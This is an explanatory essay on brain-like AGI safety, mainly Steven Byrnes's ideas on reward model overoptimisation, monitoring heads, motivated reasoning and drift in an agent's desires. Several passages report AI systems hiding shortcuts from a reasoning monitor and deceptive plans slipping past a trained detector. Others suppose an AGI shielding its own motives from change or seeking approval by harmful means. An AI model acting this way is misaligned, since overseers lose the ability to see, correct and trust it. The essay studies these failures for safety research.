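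Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied reward models, networks that score a language model's answers, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. Then they had a small model pick the best of n answers. As n grew, the small model's score for the winner kept rising, but the large model's score eventually levelled off or fell. The large model's score roughly followed

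score = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the selected answers are from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the score peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Larger reward models and more training data made the problem less severe.

One remedy is to keep the agent close to familiar behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, 2025) studied rewards that track what people want under a baseline policy but stop doing so once an agent optimises them. Penalising the agent for reaching unusual situations worked better than penalising it for unusual actions. Byrnes doubts this kind of remedy would suit an AGI, because he expects people to need AGIs that carry out unconventional plans.

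Researchers disagree about how much optimisation a critic can withstand. Gordon Seidoh Worley, replying to Byrnes's *Solving the whole AGI control problem, version 0.0001* (2021), expected even the weakest pressure to cause trouble. He understood Paul Christiano to believe that people could do a lot to correct a system before its errors became disastrous. He had also never seen a formal argument linking the amount of pressure to the chance of failure. The experiments with reward models measure this relationship for particular systems, but nobody can yet do the same for a brain-like AGI.

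### Thoughts that never reach the critic

A brain-like agent might also avoid thoughts that its critic would score badly. Byrnes describes the part of the brain that produces thoughts and the parts that assess them as working against each other, because they learn from different signals. When people's beliefs and desires conflict, they can engage in motivated reasoning.

Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*, points out that nobody spends the day opening an empty wallet in the hope of finding it full. A person's world model learns from what they see, regardless of what they want to see. But people choose where to look. Someone who wanted to believe that socialists are violent could search for stories about violent socialists and read the top 50. They would then sincerely believe it, because their world model had learned from a biased sample.

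People also direct their own thinking in this way. A person working out how to open a coconut keeps the idea of an open coconut in mind while trying out ways to get there, and keeps going because the idea is appealing. To find flaws in a widget they designed, they have to keep the idea of the widget failing in mind. If that idea is worth −5 and the interest of the puzzle is worth 2, the thought is worth −3 in total and they drop it. Organisations avoid this problem by giving the job to a separate "red team", whose members want to find a flaw.

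An AGI that badly wanted to finish a project might likewise never think through how the project could hurt someone. Its harm head would then give the plan a low score, even though the AGI wasn't trying to hide anything. People would have to prompt the AGI to think about the harm before they read the score.

The agent's concepts may shift too. Byrnes believes the brain uses valence when it sorts things into categories, so someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology may decide that Scientology isn't really a religion. Similarly, an AGI might come to think of its useful lies as tact, and a head trained to detect lying might miss them.

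Motivated reasoning has limits. Few people deceive themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. They do it much more in politics, where a false belief rarely hurts them directly. People can also learn to take pride in finding their own mistakes, which makes them more willing to look. Byrnes expects future AIs to engage in motivated reasoning too, but he thinks it may not matter much. If he is right about its limits, an AGI's beliefs should be most reliable where it soon finds out that it was wrong, which doesn't happen when it harms other people undetected.

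### Penalising what a head detects

If a head revealed something worrying, programmers might want to train the agent until the warning went away. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This is only an analogy, because a model writes its own reasoning, whereas a critic head is a separate predictor.

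The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces fewer bad thoughts, but also ones that are harder to detect. Suppose an AGI forms 1,000 plans, of which 100 are deceptive, and a deception head flags 90 of those and nothing else. Of the 910 plans it passes, 10 are deceptive, or about 1%. The programmers then penalise flagged plans until none remain. If honest plans replace 60 of the 90, and deceptive plans that the head can't recognise replace the other 30, the number of deceptive plans falls from 100 to 40. But the head flags none of those 40, so it no longer warns of deception, and the share of deceptive plans among those it passes rises to 4%.

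This is a reason to keep the monitoring heads out of the reward and out of the AGI's decisions, as Byrnes would. He doesn't argue for this in full, but the example of the 1,000 plans gives a reason. Suppose a monitoring head estimates the same true values as the critic, but with independent errors. It would score the winning plan at 2.3 on average, which is correct, because the agent didn't choose the plan for that head's errors. Separate heads help less if they make similar mistakes to the critic, as they might if they use the same features. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the head would score the winning plan at about 3.4.

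Keeping a head out of decisions has a drawback, which Byrnes noticed when he considered giving an AGI a head for some arbitrary goal, such as making it rain. An AGI that gained a lot of power could use that power to develop weather control. But if nothing motivated the AGI to think about rain, it would never make the connection, and the rain head would not respond. He expected such a head to be wildly inaccurate about actions the AGI never pursues. A monitoring head may therefore recognise what the agent usually does but be a poor guide to what else it could do.

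In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes expects that many plans to reward an AGI according to its internal activity will fail, but he considers some promising. He believes that rewards based only on outward behaviour always lead to dangerously misaligned AGIs, and in his own design the safety heads influence decisions. Programmers who followed this design would need other heads, which they had never used in training, to check whether the safety heads still worked.

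### If the heads stop learning

A head can go out of date even if nobody trains against it. Byrnes suggests training the heads on labelled videos and freezing them before the AGI starts work, but a frozen head keeps reading the same patterns of activity while the world model that produces them keeps learning.

For example, an AGI might at first model its supervisor as having one consistent set of goals, and a head learns to recognise plans that serve those goals. Later the AGI discovers that the supervisor wants different things at different times, some of which conflict. The pattern the head relied on may then fall out of use or come to represent something else, and the head's output would no longer match its label.

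Byrnes also imagines an AGI that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, decides that everything is conscious, and stops valuing human lives above rocks. A reading from the sixth year could have been accurate without predicting this change. He suggests that the AGI might have to return to labelled videos periodically to keep the heads up to date, but he isn't sure this would work.

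### If the heads keep learning

An agent's desires change as its critic keeps learning. Byrnes (2025) argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that as an agent gains experience, its desires match its reward function more and more closely, including the function's mistakes.

If the reward includes human approval, for instance, the agent might learn to want approval so much that it would kidnap people's families to get it. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. Stopping the updates too soon causes under-sculpting, which can leave the agent with a misgeneralised goal, as happened with the agents that ran past the coin.

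In ordinary machine learning, stopping training early helps when a model learns the real pattern first and the noise later. Byrnes doubts that stopping all of an agent's updates at a well-chosen moment would work the same way for motives. "Don't mislead people" is not clearly simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", since both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects an agent to learn about getting caught first, because getting caught directly annoys people. If so, stopping early would preserve the wrong motive.

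He finds it more promising to block some updates and allow others. Programmers could let an AGI develop new desires but limit their strength so that none could outweigh a desire the programmers had inserted. This wouldn't necessarily make the AGI much less capable, because it could still plan with its world model.

Human compassion may rely on a similar restriction. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers his spouse a small bubble tea in exchange for vaporising a planet of peaceful aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever know. He suggests that an innate circuit learns to recognise people from nearby faces and voices, and stops updating when nobody is there. It can still respond to the thought of someone far away, so people don't gradually learn that they can hurt those who are absent without consequence.

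An AGI might also protect its desires on its own, much as Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to start craving them. This would preserve its motives for longer, so a reading of them would also stay accurate for longer. But it would protect bad motives as firmly as good ones. Which motives it kept could depend on the order in which it learned things, or even on the random numbers used to set up its network.

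The most valuable readings would therefore come early, while people could still correct the AGI. At first it is too incompetent to interfere with its own training, and later it should understand and endorse how people update its goals. Byrnes calls the transition between these two stages terrifying.

Byrnes asks whether an AGI that values obeying the law also values having that motive. The answer could help people judge whether the motive is likely to last, because an AGI that doesn't value having it has a reason to change itself. People could compare the critic's scores for the thought of obeying the law and the thought of wanting to obey it. Byrnes expects the scores to agree in most cases, because an AGI that wants to obey the law can see that continuing to want this will lead it to obey.

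*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses the possibility that an agent's desires about future outcomes will eventually crowd out its other motives, such as honesty and helpfulness. A high score for honesty today would not rule that out.

Programmers could also examine the updates. Byrnes suggests that an AGI might build itself a button to pause, inspect and undo changes to its desires before they took effect. If programmers built one first, they could compare the critic's scores for a fixed set of thoughts before and after each change. If an update would lower the score for admitting a failure from 6 to 2, they could block it while they looked for the cause, without having to understand the rest of what the AGI had learned. But if the score stayed at 6, they would still need to check that the AGI's concept of admitting a failure hadn't changed.

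### How far might its concepts drift?

Byrnes thinks people are too confident that an AGI would extend a concept like "human flourishing" sensibly to new situations. The phrase partly just means "good". When people ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they imagine it from several angles and notice how they feel about it. An AGI without human-like social instincts couldn't consult those feelings, so it might make mistakes that seem obvious to us.

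A reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* was more hopeful, arguing that models like Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from human writing and later training. People also learn much of their morality from culture, not just instinct. For most of history hardly anyone objected to slavery, even among those who saw slaves suffer every day. Ideas such as utilitarianism began as deliberate reasoning, and some people now find them intuitively compelling. If the reader is right, an AGI could pick up decent values from human writing, and its concepts might hold up better than Byrnes expects. The same argument implies that reasoning alone can change a critic's value estimates, so a log of the agent's rewards would not show every change.

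Byrnes anticipated part of this reply. He thinks language models can judge strange futures because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so those futures aren't really new to them. But an AGI might face situations as unfamiliar as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian.

Others expect milder failures than Byrnes does. Christiano has argued for a less drastic outcome than an AGI that turns on humanity, and John Wentworth has suggested that an AGI might settle on human values because they are simpler than the alternatives. Byrnes leans towards expecting blatant failure but admits he has no crisp argument for it. In *My AGI safety research* (December 2025), he disliked every option between under- and over-sculpting, and he still felt quite confused about how an AGI's concepts would change as it learned.
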